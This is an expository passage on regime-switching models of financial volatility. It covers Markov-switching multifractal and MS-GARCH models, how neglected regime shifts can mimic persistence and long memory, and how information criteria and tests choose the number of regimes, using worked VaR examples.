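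The Markov-switching multifractal model, which Laurent Calvet and Adlai Fisher developed, has a great many regimes but few parameters. The variance is a product,

Vₜ = σ² × M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ,

in which each multiplier equals either m or 2 − m. Every day, multiplier k has a probability γₖ of a fresh draw, with the two values equally likely, and otherwise keeps its value. The probabilities follow the rule

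γₖ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)^(b^(k−1)), with b greater than 1,

so each multiplier changes more often than the one before it. The four parameters σ, m, b and γ₁ are enough for any number of multipliers. Ten multipliers give 1,024 regimes, for which an unrestricted transition matrix would contain over a million free probabilities.

Suppose m is 1.4, b is 2 and the fastest of ten multipliers gets a new draw every second day on average. The slowest then gets one about every three years. The long-run kurtosis is 3 × 1.16¹⁰, or 13.2, close to the 13.8 of the S&P 500. The highest possible standard deviation is 5.4 times the long-run one, compared with 1.8 times in the two-regime example. After a burst of volatility, the fast multipliers change within days, while the slow ones may stay high for years. The decline in volatility therefore resembles a power law over a wide range of horizons, although it eventually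 becomes geometric. The filter for an ordinary HMM works for this model without changes.

### GARCH inside each regime

For daily and weekly returns, switching between constant variances misses part of the clustering, according to earlier studies that Haas and Mittnik (2008), in *Multivariate Regime Switching GARCH with an Application to International Stock Markets*, cite. Klaassen found the same in the dollar's exchange rates from 1978 to 1997. Two regimes with constant variances fitted the yen better than GARCH did, but fitted the pound and the mark worse, and clustering remained within regimes in all three. MS-GARCH therefore lets the regime choose the GARCH parameters:

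Vₜ = ω(sₜ) + α(sₜ) rₜ₋₁² + β(sₜ) Vₜ₋₁.

The last term makes the likelihood hard to compute. Each day's variance depends on that day's regime and the previous day's variance, so yesterday's variance depends on every regime since the start of the sample. In an ordinary HMM, all the paths that lead to turbulence today imply the same emission distribution, so the filter can add up their probabilities without keeping track of the earlier regimes. In MS-GARCH, two paths that both end in turbulence imply different variances today, so the filter can't merge them. With K regimes and T days, the likelihood is therefore a sum over K^T paths that no recursion can shorten.

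Cai, and separately Hamilton and Susmel, avoided the problem in 1994 by dropping the β term, so that the variance depends on only a few recent regimes. However, replacing one β takes many lagged squared returns. In Klaassen's exchange-rate data, models with up to four lags in each regime still left volatility clustering in the pound and the mark. Restoring β in the turbulent regime removed the clustering and raised the log-likelihood by 39 and 23 points, with two fewer parameters.

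Gray kept the β term in a 1996 model but replaced yesterday's variance with an average over regimes. In the notation of the filter, with Vₜ(j) for the variance if today's regime is j,

Vₜ(j) = ω(j) + α(j) rₜ₋₁² + β(j) Σᵢ uₜ₋₁(i) Vₜ₋₁(i).

Here uₜ₋₁(i) is the predicted probability of regime i for yesterday, which takes no account of yesterday's return. There are now only K variances to carry forward each day. Klaassen keeps this structure and changes the weights to

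P(sₜ₋₁ = i | sₜ = j, returns through t − 1) = wₜ₋₁(i) a(i, j) / uₜ(j).

These weights use both yesterday's return and the information that today's regime gives about yesterday's. With the probabilities from the two-regime example on the day after the 3% fall, Gray's average gives the turbulent variance a weight of 2% whatever today's regime is. Klaassen's gives it 99.95% if today is turbulent and 47% if today is calm. Klaassen's version fitted all three currencies better, by 4 to 12 points of log-likelihood. It also yields variance forecasts for any horizon by a simple recursion, which Klaassen could not obtain from Gray's version.

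A third solution changes the model. Haas, Mittnik and Paolella (2004), in *A New Approach to Markov-Switching GARCH Models*, run K GARCH equations side by side:

Vₜ(j) = ω(j) + α(j) rₜ₋₁² + β(j) Vₜ₋₁(j).

Each equation uses only its own past variances and each day's actual return, whichever regime produced that return. The regime determines only which of the K variances applies. Because the variances depend on past returns alone, the ordinary filter gives the exact likelihood. Haas and Mittnik defend the design by arguing that a GARCH equation is shorthand for a long weighted sum of past squared returns. They reason that if each regime has its own weights, it needs its own running total, so there is no reason to include another regime's variance in its equation.

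The choice between the path-dependent and parallel models affects risk forecasts when the regime switches. Suppose the turbulent equation has ω = 0.2, α = 0.05 and β = 0.90, and the market turns turbulent after a long calm spell with a standard deviation of 0.7%. In the original path-dependent model, the low variance of the calm spell carries over, so the first turbulent day has a standard deviation of about 0.8%. In the parallel model, the standard deviation is about 1.5% because the turbulent equation was already running during the calm spell. Chaudhary (2026), in *Multi-Scale Markov-Switching GARCH*, applies the parallel model to the euro-dollar exchange rate and considers the missing carry-over an acceptable limitation in return for an exact likelihood. The immediate jump may be an advantage for a risk manager.

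Ardia and colleagues also use the parallel equations but require α + β to be below one in every regime. Klaassen's conditions are looser because they allow a regime in which variance tends to grow, provided it ends soon enough. For example, α + β could be as high as 1.03 in the turbulent regime if it is 0.9 in the calm regime and the transition matrix is the one from the two-regime example. Analysts can still estimate the original model by simulating regime paths, and Ardia and colleagues point to Bayesian and Monte Carlo EM methods for doing so.

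### Shifts in the variance level that look like lasting shocks

When researchers fit a single GARCH model to daily data, the estimate of α + β is usually close to one, which implies that shocks to volatility last for months. Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1990), in *Persistence in Variance, Structural Change, and the GARCH Model*, argued that much of this persistence may not be real.

1. The average level of variance shifts from time to time and stays at its new level for long periods.
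2. A GARCH model has only one long-run level, and its forecasts return to that level at a rate set by α + β.
3. During a long spell of high variance, returns stay large, so a model whose forecasts fell back quickly would be wrong day after day.
4. The estimate of α + β therefore rises towards one, even if individual shocks fade quickly within each period.

In the two-regime example, which is an extreme case, today's return has no effect on tomorrow's variance within a regime. Yet a GARCH model that matches the autocorrelations of the example's squared returns has α + β of 0.95, the sum of the two staying probabilities minus one. If both regimes lasted ten times as long, α + β would be 0.995 and a shock would appear to have a half-life of 138 days.

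Hillebrand (2004), in *Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models*, explains the effect geometrically. In a plot of each day's variance against the previous day's, each period forms a cluster around a point on the 45-degree line. A single line fitted through several clusters has a slope near one, whatever the slope within each cluster. In a simulated series with two shifts in level, the slope was about 0.30 within each segment and 0.98 when Hillebrand fitted one model to the whole series. The example favors Hillebrand's argument, since each shift was several times larger than the ordinary variation within a segment. The proof for GARCH also assumes that the analyst can observe the variance directly. Hillebrand conjectures that the result holds when the variance has to be estimated, and cites simulations in support.

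This account predicts that estimates of α + β rise with the length of the sample, because a longer period is more likely to include a shift in level. Krämer and Tameze Azamo (2006), in *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model*, found this pattern in published estimates from daily data. An estimate for the S&P index over 750 days in the 1950s was 0.831, a half-life of under four days, while one for 1928 to 1991 was 0.997, a half-life of about 230 days. The average for thirty stocks in the data of Lamoureux and Lastrapes was 0.978. Calendar time seems to matter more than the number of observations, because some 3,000 hourly returns gave estimates of only 0.4 to 0.7.

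Lamoureux and Lastrapes tested the idea on daily stock returns and in simulations, and both tests showed that measured persistence is sensitive to neglected shifts. But allowing for shifts will tend to lower α + β even if there were none, because if variance drifts slowly, separate levels for each subperiod will absorb much of the drift. A long-memory process could also produce the rise in measured persistence with sample length. Better evidence comes from models that allow for both explanations. In Klaassen's MS-GARCH fits, α + β in the turbulent regime was only slightly lower than in the single GARCH for all three currencies, so the regimes explained some of the persistence in those data but left most of it.

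Neglected regimes may also distort α instead of the sum α + β. For the euro-dollar rate from 2021 to 2025, Chaudhary's single GARCH model had a sum of only 0.91 but an α of 0.30, at least three times the usual value. Chaudhary attributes this to unmodelled regimes, which would make the model overreact to each return. This explanation is plausible, but results from one currency pair aren't enough to establish it.

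### Rare switches that look like long memory

An HMM has short memory because its correlations fade geometrically, but Diebold and Inoue (2001) showed in *Long Memory and Regime Switching* that it can look like a long-memory process if it rarely switches regimes. They define memory by how fast the variance of a sum of T observations grows with T. This variance grows in proportion to T for a short-memory process and as T^(2d+1), where d is positive, for a long-memory process.

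Consider a series whose mean switches between two values, with the same small probability q of switching each day in either direction. The correlation between the means h days apart is (1 − 2q)^h. Adding up over all gaps gives roughly 1/(2q), so over a long sample the variance of the sum grows in proportion to T/q. For a fixed q this is short memory. Now suppose that longer samples come with rarer switches, so that q is proportional to 1/T^δ, with δ between 0 and 1. The variance then grows as T^(1+δ), which is exactly what a long-memory process with d = δ/2 would produce. If the two switching probabilities shrink at different rates δ₀ and δ₁, the published result, as Krämer and Tameze Azamo quote it, is

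d = ½ max{min(δ₀, δ₁) − |δ₀ − δ₁|, 0}.

Diebold and Inoue let a market's switching probability depend on how much data a researcher has collected. They call this a thought experiment, and nobody believes markets work this way, but it describes the ordinary situation of an analyst whose sample contains only a few switches.

Diebold and Inoue used simulations to test whether this matters in samples of realistic size. In an earlier draft, *Long Memory and Structural Change* (1999), they generated 10,000 series for each setting, with a mean that switched between 0 and 1 plus noise, and applied a standard test of the hypothesis that d is zero. With both staying probabilities at 0.99 and 1,000 observations, the test wrongly indicated long memory in 98% of the series. At 0.95, the rate was 38% with 1,000 observations and 17% with 4,000. At 0.999, it rose from 63% with 1,000 observations to 96% with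 3,500, and would start to fall only in longer samples. The test also rejected the hypothesis in roughly 8% to 17% of series that were practically pure noise, although its nominal error rate is 5%.

These simulations switch the mean and not the variance. They still apply to volatility, because when the variance of returns switches, so does the mean of absolute returns. In the two-regime example, absolute returns average 0.56% on calm days and 1.60% on turbulent ones. Kraemer (2008) treats volatility directly in *Long Memory with Markov-Switching GARCH*, deriving conditions under which squared returns from an MS-GARCH model have long memory when the transition probabilities vary over time. In actual returns, Mikosch and Stărică found shifts in variance that could produce the slow decay of autocorrelations in absolute returns. The largest shift came between 1973 and 1975, around the oil crisis.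 A single GARCH model described the first ten years of their data well but not the whole series.

Rydén, Teräsvirta and Åsbrink reported in 1998 that HMMs fitted to daily returns reproduce long memory poorly, which seems to contradict the claim that rare regime switches can imitate it. Diebold and Inoue reply that nine of the ten fitted models had at least one staying probability well below one, so the switches were not rare. The correlations in the tenth did decay very slowly. The two findings are compatible, because regimes can imitate long memory even though those fitted by maximum likelihood often don't.

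Conversely, tests for structural breaks often indicate breaks in long-memory data that contain none. Diebold and Inoue warn against concluding that long memory is "spurious" whenever switching could explain it. When the sample contains few switches, they regard the two as different labels for the same phenomenon. Long memory may even be the better label for forecasting. They cite Clements and Krolzig, who found that simple autoregressions often forecast better than Markov-switching models, even on data generated by a Markov-switching process.

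### Which differences matter at which horizon

The differences that matter for a one-day VaR are in the current level of volatility, the response to the last few returns and the shape of the tails. After a 3% fall, the two-regime example gave a VaR of 4.59% and its matched GARCH gave 3.02%, although their correlations were practically the same. The speed at which shocks fade affects the VaR only indirectly, through the weight that older returns receive in the estimate of today's volatility.

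At longer horizons, forecasts depend mainly on how fast volatility decays toward its long-run level. Suppose that every model forecasts a standard deviation of 1.9% for tomorrow and has a long-run value of 1.09%. The table gives each model's forecast of the average daily standard deviation over different horizons, calculated as the square root of the average variance. The long-memory row assumes that excess variance fades at the power-law rate of the S&P 500 correlations.

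| How the excess variance fades | 1 day | 10 days | 60 days | 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 5% a day (two-regime example, matched GARCH) | 1.90% | 1.77% | 1.40% | 1.18% |
| By 1% a day (GARCH with inflated persistence) | 1.90% | 1.87% | 1.74% | 1.44% |
| As a power of time (long memory) | 1.90% | 1.62% | 1.41% | 1.29% |
| Never (structural break) | 1.90% | 1.90% | 1.90% | 1.90% |

Over 250 trading days, the forecasts imply annual volatility between 19% and 30%. An insurer or pension fund that plans a year ahead has to make an assumption about the decay, while a trading desk with a one-day limit can largely ignore it.

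Klaassen's exchange-rate forecasts show the problem. When the single-regime GARCH forecast was above its median, each further one-unit increase in the forecast came with an increase in measured variance of only 0.55 units over one day and 0.43 over ten. The high forecasts were too high, which Klaassen attributes to shocks fading too slowly in the model. MS-GARCH forecasts explained 4.1% of the variation in measured variance at one day, compared with 3.4% for single-regime GARCH, and 15.6% compared with 9.9% at ten days.

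The horizon also determines how much the possibility of a calm market turning turbulent adds to VaR. On the quiet evening before the fall in the two-regime example, it added only about 0.1 percentage points to the one-day VaR, which few backtests could detect. Over ten days, an analyst who believed that a structural break had made the market permanently calm would have forecast a VaR of 5.1% instead of 6.6%.

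## What misspecification means, and why it shows up as extra regimes

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the returns. Examples are a two-regime model fitted to a market with long memory and a GARCH model fitted to a market with regimes. Whether a model is misspecified depends on the market as well as the model. For returns from the two-regime example, a one-regime normal model is misspecified and a two-regime model is correct. A three-regime model is also correct, because two of its regimes can share a standard deviation.

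Three faults other than misspecification can lead to bad forecasts. Estimation error arises when the model is right but the sample is short, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For example, ten years of data might only place the average length of a calm spell between 70 and 180 days. A coding error, such as averaging the regimes' VaRs instead of inverting the mixture distribution, gives a wrong forecast even if every parameter is correct. The market can also change after the model is fitted. If the probability of staying in the calm regime fell from 0.99 to 0.97 next year, a model that was right for the whole sample would give wrong forecasts.

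Simulation helps to separate these faults. An analyst can generate returns from the model with known parameters, fit the model to those returns and check how closely the estimates match the parameters. This tests the code and measures the estimation error, but it can't reveal misspecification, because the simulated returns satisfy the model's assumptions by construction.

### Where the estimates settle when no setting is right

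Divided by the number of days n, the log-likelihood is the average log density of the model's one-day-ahead forecasts:

(1/n) log L(θ) = (1/n) Σₜ log p(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters. Douc and Moulines (2012), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Misspecified Hidden Markov Models*, worked out what happens to this average when the true process need not be an HMM at all. For each θ it converges to a constant ℓ(θ), and the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ₙ converges to the set of parameters for which that constant is largest:

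d(θ̂ₙ, Θ*) → 0 with probability one, where Θ* = arg max ℓ(θ)

and d is the distance from the estimate to the set. The members of Θ* are the pseudo-true parameters. They are also the ones that minimise the relative entropy between the truth and the model. For a single day with true density g and model density f, relative entropy is

D = ∫ g(r) ln [g(r) / f(r)] dr,

which is the average amount of log density that a forecaster loses by using f instead of g. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For a series of returns, the theorem uses the corresponding rate per day.

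The returns must be stationary and ergodic, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time and can be learned from one long history. The theorem therefore does not cover a market that changes permanently after fitting. The remaining conditions are mild. Roughly, the influence of the starting regime must fade, and the emission densities must be positive and not too large. The limit on size rules out a regime that collapses onto a single day. For switching models whose transition probabilities vary over time, *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Regime-Switching Models* (2020) credits Pouzo and colleagues with a similar result and with showing that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples.

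### A good fit with the wrong tail

The simplest case is a one-regime normal model with zero mean, fitted to returns from the two-regime example. Apart from a constant,

ℓ(σ) = −ln σ − E(r²) / (2σ²),

which is largest when σ² equals the average squared return, 1.192. The estimated standard deviation therefore converges to 1.09%, and the VaR forecasts converge to those in the third column.

| VaR level | True long-run VaR | VaR from the best-fitting normal | How often losses exceed the forecast |
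|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62% | 1.80% | 4.1% of days |
| 1% | 3.29% | 2.54% | 2.1% of days |
| 0.1% | 5.15% | 3.37% | 0.92% of days |

The fitted model slightly overstates risk at the 5% level. At the 1% level it has twice as many exceptions as it should, and at the 0.1% level nine times as many. A longer sample would narrow the confidence interval around 2.54% without moving it towards 3.29%.

Maximum likelihood tolerates this because it averages over all days, and only one day in a hundred falls in the 1% tail. Suppose a model is perfect except that it halves the probability of losses beyond the true 1% VaR and spreads the missing half a per cent over all other outcomes. Its relative entropy is

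0.01 ln(0.01/0.005) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.995) ≈ 0.0019 per day.

Misjudging the standard deviation of a normal distribution by about 4.5% lowers the expected log-likelihood as much as halving the tail probability does. If a model can't get both right, maximum likelihood will therefore correct a 5% error in volatility even if that halves the estimated tail probability. A risk manager would usually rather accept the volatility error and get the tail right.

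### What an extra regime has to earn

One way to reduce misspecification is to add regimes. The maximised likelihood never falls when the analyst adds one, so it can't show where to stop. The usual remedy is a criterion that charges for each of the p free parameters:

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p ln n

ICL = −2 log L꜀ + p ln n

The analyst fits models with different numbers of regimes and keeps the one with the lowest criterion value. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) explains the aims of the three criteria. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well the model would predict new data, and its penalty corrects for the model fitting its own sample better than new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is meant to select the model that is most probably true. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL)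 replaces L with L꜀, the joint likelihood of the returns and the single most probable path of regimes. It favours regimes whose distributions overlap little, which is a drawback for returns because calm and turbulent returns both centre on roughly zero.

With zero means and normal emissions, a model with K regimes has K standard deviations and K(K − 1) free transition probabilities, or K² parameters in all. Going from two regimes to three adds five parameters. With 2,516 days of data, the third regime must raise the log-likelihood by more than 5 to improve the AIC and by more than about 19.6 to improve the BIC.

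These thresholds are high for an error confined to the tail. The model that halves the tail probability loses 0.0019 points a day. Even if a third regime corrected that error completely, selecting it would take, on average, ten years of daily data under AIC and 48 years under BIC.

The theory behind AIC and BIC is also weak here, because it assumes a single best setting of the parameters, while a model with a surplus regime can produce the same distribution of returns with many different settings. Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2024), in *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, say that nobody has yet derived a theoretical justification for using either criterion to choose the number of regimes in an HMM.

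In simulations with a correct model, BIC does not tend to select too many regimes. Khalil and Leung (2026), in *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models*, generated series from normal regimes whose means were one unit apart. With three regimes and a 0.95 probability of staying in the current one, BIC selected the right number in every series, even when the standard deviation within a regime was 0.8. When the regime was drawn independently for each observation and the standard deviation was 0.5 or more, BIC never found all three. With eight true regimes, it selected 1.7 too few on average. Persistence helps because neighbouring observations then carry information about each other's regime.

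### Testing one regime against two

The usual likelihood-ratio test gives the wrong critical value for testing whether a second regime exists, because some of the two-regime model's parameters have no meaning when there is only one regime. The test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood from the larger model with a chi-squared distribution. A two-regime model with zero means has three more parameters than a one-regime model, so the test would incorrectly put the 5% critical value at 7.8.

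If both regimes have the same standard deviation, the transition probabilities don't affect the likelihood. If the market starts calm and the calm regime never ends, the turbulent standard deviation doesn't affect it either. A one-regime market therefore corresponds to ridges of parameter settings with equal likelihood in the two-regime model, some of which lie at the edge of the allowed range, where a probability is zero or one. The chi-squared result requires a single point inside that range, with the likelihood curving away from it like a parabola. The slope that the usual theory relies on can also be zero everywhere along a ridge.

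Hansen (1992), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test under Nonstandard Conditions*, avoided the problem by deriving an upper bound on the distribution of a standardised version of the statistic. A test based on this bound is valid but conservative, meaning it rejects too rarely. When Hansen applied it to Hamilton's model of US output, it could not reject an ordinary autoregression with one regime. An early valid test therefore did not support the application that made these models popular, but because the test is conservative, this is only weak evidence against regimes.

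Cho and White (2007), in *Testing for Regime Switching*, simplified the problem by treating the returns as a mixture, which ignores the persistence of the regimes and therefore, in daily returns, the volatility clustering. Carter and Steigerwald (2012), in *Testing for Regime Switching: A Comment*, showed that in a model with autoregression the estimates behind the test need not converge to the true values. Responding to an earlier draft of the comment, Cho and White accepted the correction in *Testing for Regime Switching: Rejoinder* (2011) and gave conditions under which the test still detects regimes in large samples.

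Later work made it possible to compare larger numbers of regimes. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018), in *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models*, derived the large-sample distribution of the statistic for M regimes against M + 1. They also proved that a parametric bootstrap works:

1. Fit models with M and M + 1 regimes to the returns and record the gain in log-likelihood.
2. Simulate many series from the fitted M-regime model.
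3. Fit both models to each simulated series and record the gain again.
4. Reject M regimes if few of the simulated gains are as large as the actual one.

Their results also show that regimes that differ only slightly can be hard to detect. Two normal regimes with nearly equal means look almost exactly like one regime with a slightly larger variance. In the hardest cases, the smallest detectable difference shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times as much in an ordinary problem.

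Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour (2024) provide software for several of these tests in *MSTest*, including their own simulation-based likelihood-ratio tests. Their tests can compare a model with M regimes to one with any larger number, and one version controls the rate of false rejections even in small samples.

None of this removes the effect of misspecification. MSTest simulates its comparison series with normal errors, so rejecting one regime means rejecting one *normal* regime. Independent returns from a single heavy-tailed distribution would also produce a rejection in a large enough sample, because two normal distributions fit heavy tails better than one. A valid test can establish that M normal regimes are too few to describe the data, but not that the market actually has another condition.

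### How surplus regimes absorb other errors

Pohle and colleagues measured how often this kind of confusion occurs. They simulated data from a process with two true regimes and a 10% chance of leaving either one at each step. In seven scenarios they added a feature that the fitted models ignored, and in an eighth the model was correct. Each scenario had 100 series of 5,000 observations, or about 20 years of daily data. They fitted models with two to five regimes, each from 150 random starting points.

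| Feature missing from the fitted model | AIC picks two | BIC picks two | ICL picks two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Outliers, in 0.5% of observations | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| Heavy tail in one regime's emission distribution | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Sojourn times not geometric in one regime | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Switching depends on the last two regimes | 0% | 2% | 92% |
| Switching depends on the time of day | 0% | 14% | 100% |
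| Level drifts within each regime | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Differences between individuals | 3% | 79% | 96% |

BIC selected two regimes, the true number, in every series where the model was correct, but three in every series where the emission distribution had the wrong shape or the sojourn times were not geometric. AIC did much worse, selecting too many regimes in 63% of series even with a correct model. ICL did well, largely because the two true regimes were easy to tell apart, but it did much worse than BIC in two further scenarios where the regimes overlapped more.

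The percentages don't carry over to returns because the simulated data imitate the step lengths of moving animals, using gamma distributions with means of 0.5 and 4. Pohle and colleagues also point out that milder violations would have had smaller effects. But share returns have several of these features at once, and in Klaassen's exchange-rate data, volatility clustering remained within each regime.

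In the heavy-tail scenario, the third regime appears partly for an algebraic reason. Suppose turbulent returns in the two-regime example are a mixture, with a standard deviation of 1.5% on 90% of turbulent days and 4.5% on the other 10%, picked at random. The overall standard deviation of turbulent days is still about 2.0%. This process has two regimes, one with a heavy tail, but a three-regime model with normal emissions reproduces it exactly.

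| Today | Tomorrow calm | Tomorrow turbulent, ordinary | Tomorrow turbulent, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Turbulent, ordinary | 0.04 | 0.864 | 0.096 |
| Turbulent, extreme | 0.04 | 0.864 | 0.096 |

The last two rows are identical, so the probabilities for tomorrow's regime are the same after an extreme day as after an ordinary turbulent one. Visits to the "extreme regime" last 1.1 days on average. When a fitted regime has a much wider distribution than the others and hardly any persistence, a badly chosen emission distribution is a likely cause.

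A wrong assumption about sojourn times tends to have a different effect, adding a regime that nearly duplicates an existing one. In Pohle and colleagues' version of this scenario, the third regime had almost the same emission distribution as the first, with an average mean of 0.47 against 0.54. By moving between the two, the chain could approximate sojourn times that a single regime can't produce.

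A moderate error in the tail lowers the likelihood only slightly, but days to which the model assigns almost no probability lower it sharply. In the original two-regime example, a 10% fall out of a calm market has a log density of −18.0. Adding a third regime with a standard deviation of 5% and a daily probability of one in a thousand raises this to −11.4. Four such days in ten years would add 26 points to the log-likelihood, minus about 2.5 for the probability taken from other days. The net gain of about 24 exceeds BIC's threshold of 19.6, so four days can be enough for a third regime to be selected.

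More data makes surplus regimes more likely. If an extra regime improves the average log density by a fixed amount, its total gain grows in proportion to the number of observations, n, while BIC's penalty grows only with ln n. Dupont and colleagues repeated much of the experiment with three true regimes and found this pattern. In two scenarios, for models that included the time of day, BIC chose the right number of regimes half as often with 12,000 observations as with 5,000. When the data contained outliers, AIC and BIC consistently chose too many regimes. The alternative proposed by Dupont and colleagues penalises both rarely visited regimes and regimes with similar means, and it found the right number in every series with outliers. They did not test it on models whose emission distributions had the wrong shape.

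Financial samples can be very long. Khalil and Leung fitted models to 825,336 events in the order book for Microsoft shares, all from 26 January 2026. BIC was lowest at 30 regimes, the most they had tried. With that many observations, an extra parameter lowers BIC if it raises the average log density by about 0.000008. Their own method, which discounts regimes that are rare or behave alike, selected 15. The true number of regimes, if there is one, is unknown, so the example shows how far the two methods can disagree but not which is closer.

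The results in *Are Information Criteria Good Enough to Choose the Right the Number* (Nasri, Rémillard and Thioub, 2023) are compatible with Pohle and colleagues', although the paper presents them as the opposite. In its simulations, BIC was the best method for normal emissions, with ICL close behind. The results are compatible because Nasri and colleagues fitted models of the same kind as the one that generated the data, and BIC also performed perfectly in Pohle and colleagues' scenario with a correct model.

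### Whether a forecaster should mind

A forecaster can reply that none of this matters, because a regime is a device for building a flexible predictive distribution and an extra one is welcome if it improves the forecast. Pohle and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a share market has a finite number of states, but they say HMMs can still forecast returns well.

The example with extreme turbulent days supports the reply. If we know today is turbulent, we can compare the true three-regime forecast with the forecast from a two-regime model that has the correct transition matrix and overall standard deviation for turbulent days.

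| Forecast for tomorrow | Two normal regimes | Three normal regimes |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 1% | 4.65% | 5.68% |
| ES at 1% | 5.34% | 7.81% |

Losses would exceed the two-regime VaR on 1.5% of such days instead of 1%, and the two-regime ES is about a third too low. Adding the third regime corrects both, whether or not it corresponds to a real market condition.

Pohle and colleagues' simulations also give the reply some support. A third gamma regime adds six parameters, so with 5,000 observations BIC selects it only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 25.6 points. The rise was that large in every series with a heavy-tailed regime or non-geometric sojourn times. Subtracting AIC's six-point penalty for overfitting leaves nearly 20 points, which suggests that the surplus regime would also improve one-step density forecasts on new data. But 20 points over 5,000 observations raises the density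 by only about 0.4% per observation, and the gain need not come from the tail.

Adding a third regime improved some parameter estimates but not others. With outliers, it moved the estimated mean of the second regime from 4.11 to 3.99, against a true value of 4. With non-geometric sojourn times, it improved the estimates for the second regime but worsened those for the first. When switching depended on the last two regimes, the emission estimates did not improve.

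Lehéricy (2018), in *Nonasymptotic control of the MLE for misspecified nonparametric hidden Markov models*, gives the forecaster's argument a mathematical form. With high probability, the relative entropy between the truth and the fitted model is at most

(1 + η) × min over models [distance from the truth to the best version of the model + penalty] + C (ln n)⁸/n,

where η is a small positive number and C does not depend on n. For a fixed number of regimes the distance never shrinks, however long the sample. More regimes reduce it and raise the penalty, and since the penalty can fall as n grows, longer samples justify more regimes. There need not be a true number at all. However, the result assumes that the process forgets its past exponentially fast, which excludes long memory. It is also no practical guide to the size of the error, because for 2,516 days (ln n)⁸/n alone is about 5,600.

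Nasri and colleagues propose a selection rule that suits a forecaster better than BIC does. For each day, they compute the probability the model gave to a return no higher than the one that occurred. If the model is right, these probabilities are independent and spread evenly between zero and one. The rule starts with one regime and adds more until a test of even spread no longer rejects the model. They say that daily asset returns need four regimes for two years of data and up to six for longer series. A longer history may contain new market conditions, but the number would tend to rise even without them, because more data lets the test detect smaller errors. The test measures the mismatch over the whole distribution, so a model that is wrong about the 1% tail can still pass.

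Extra regimes increase estimation error. The 18-regime models of Alswaidan and colleagues have 306 free transition probabilities, estimated from 2,515 day-to-day moves, or about eight moves for each. Their 5% VaR still had close to the expected number of exceptions over 572 days, so imprecise transition probabilities did not ruin the forecast at that level. At the 1% level, fewer than six exceptions would be expected over the same period, too few to tell whether the extra regimes help with the largest losses, which matter most to a risk manager.

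The reply also applies only to forecasts. A fund that sells shares whenever the model enters its "extreme" regime relies on that regime lasting. In the example with extreme turbulent days, the regime would be over by the next day 90% of the time.

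## Errors from the assumption about how long regimes last

Pohle and colleagues showed in simulations that a wrong assumption about sojourn times is enough to make BIC select a regime that does not exist. The assumption is easy to overlook because it comes with the choice of a Markov chain, which fixes the shape of the distribution of sojourn times and leaves only its average to estimate.

### Why the time already spent never matters

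Let a be the staying probability of a regime. A visit lasts exactly d days if the chain stays d − 1 times and then leaves, so the sojourn time D follows

P(D = d) = a^(d−1) (1 − a),

which is the geometric distribution. The probability that a visit lasts longer than d days is a^d. For a visit that has already lasted d days, the probability of at least k more is therefore a^(d+k)/a^d = a^k, and d has dropped out. In the two-regime example, turbulence has a 4% chance of ending tomorrow if it began this morning, and a 4% chance if it began six months ago.

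The most likely length of any visit is a single day. Turbulent visits in the example average 25 days, but half end within 17 days and nearly a fifth within five, while one in 60 lasts more than a hundred. The standard deviation of their length is √a/(1 − a), or 24.5 days, almost the same as the mean. No staying probability can make turbulent visits usually last between 20 and 30 days, or make most of them end within a week while a few last a year.

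### How the transition matrix sets the decay of volatility

Nobody observes sojourn times in market data, but they leave a trace in the correlation between absolute returns. Write mⱼ for the average absolute return in regime j and πⱼ for the regime's long-run share of days. Once the regimes on two days are given, the two returns are independent, so

E(|rₜ| |rₜ₊ₕ|) = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ mᵢ aₕ(i, j) mⱼ,

where aₕ(i, j) is the probability of being in regime j h days after being in regime i. These probabilities are the entries of the transition matrix multiplied by itself h times. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor λ by which the matrix merely rescales some vector, called an eigenvector. A transition matrix always has the eigenvalue 1. If it has a full set of eigenvectors, then

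aₕ(i, j) = πⱼ + Σₖ uₖ(i) vₖ(j) λₖ^h,

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 eigenvalues, and uₖ and vₖ are their right and left eigenvectors. The πⱼ term contributes the squared average of |r|, which the covariance subtracts. What remains is

corr(|rₜ|, |rₜ₊ₕ|) = Σₖ Cₖ λₖ^h, with Cₖ = [Σᵢ πᵢ mᵢ uₖ(i)] [Σⱼ vₖ(j) mⱼ] / Var(|r|).

With K regimes, the autocorrelation of absolute returns at lag h is a sum of at most K − 1 geometric terms. With two regimes it is a single term, Cλ^h, where λ is the sum of the staying probabilities minus one and C is π₁π₂(m₁ − m₂)²/Var(|r|). Here πᵢ is the long-run probability of regime i, and mᵢ is the mean absolute return in that regime. In the two-regime example, the autocorrelation is 0.284 × 0.95^h.

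Timmermann (1999), in *Moments of Markov Switching Models*, derived the corresponding result for squared returns. With two regimes and zero means, their covariance h days apart is

π₁π₂ (σ₂² − σ₁²)² (a₁₁ + a₂₂ − 1)^h,

where a₁₁ and a₂₂ are the staying probabilities. Squared returns cluster only if the two staying probabilities add up to more than one. Timmermann also suspected that such models can generate only limited persistence in squared returns. There is a limit on the level of the correlation as well as on its decay. With zero-mean normal emissions and any number of regimes, the correlation between squared returns stays below one third, because the randomness of returns within each regime dilutes it.

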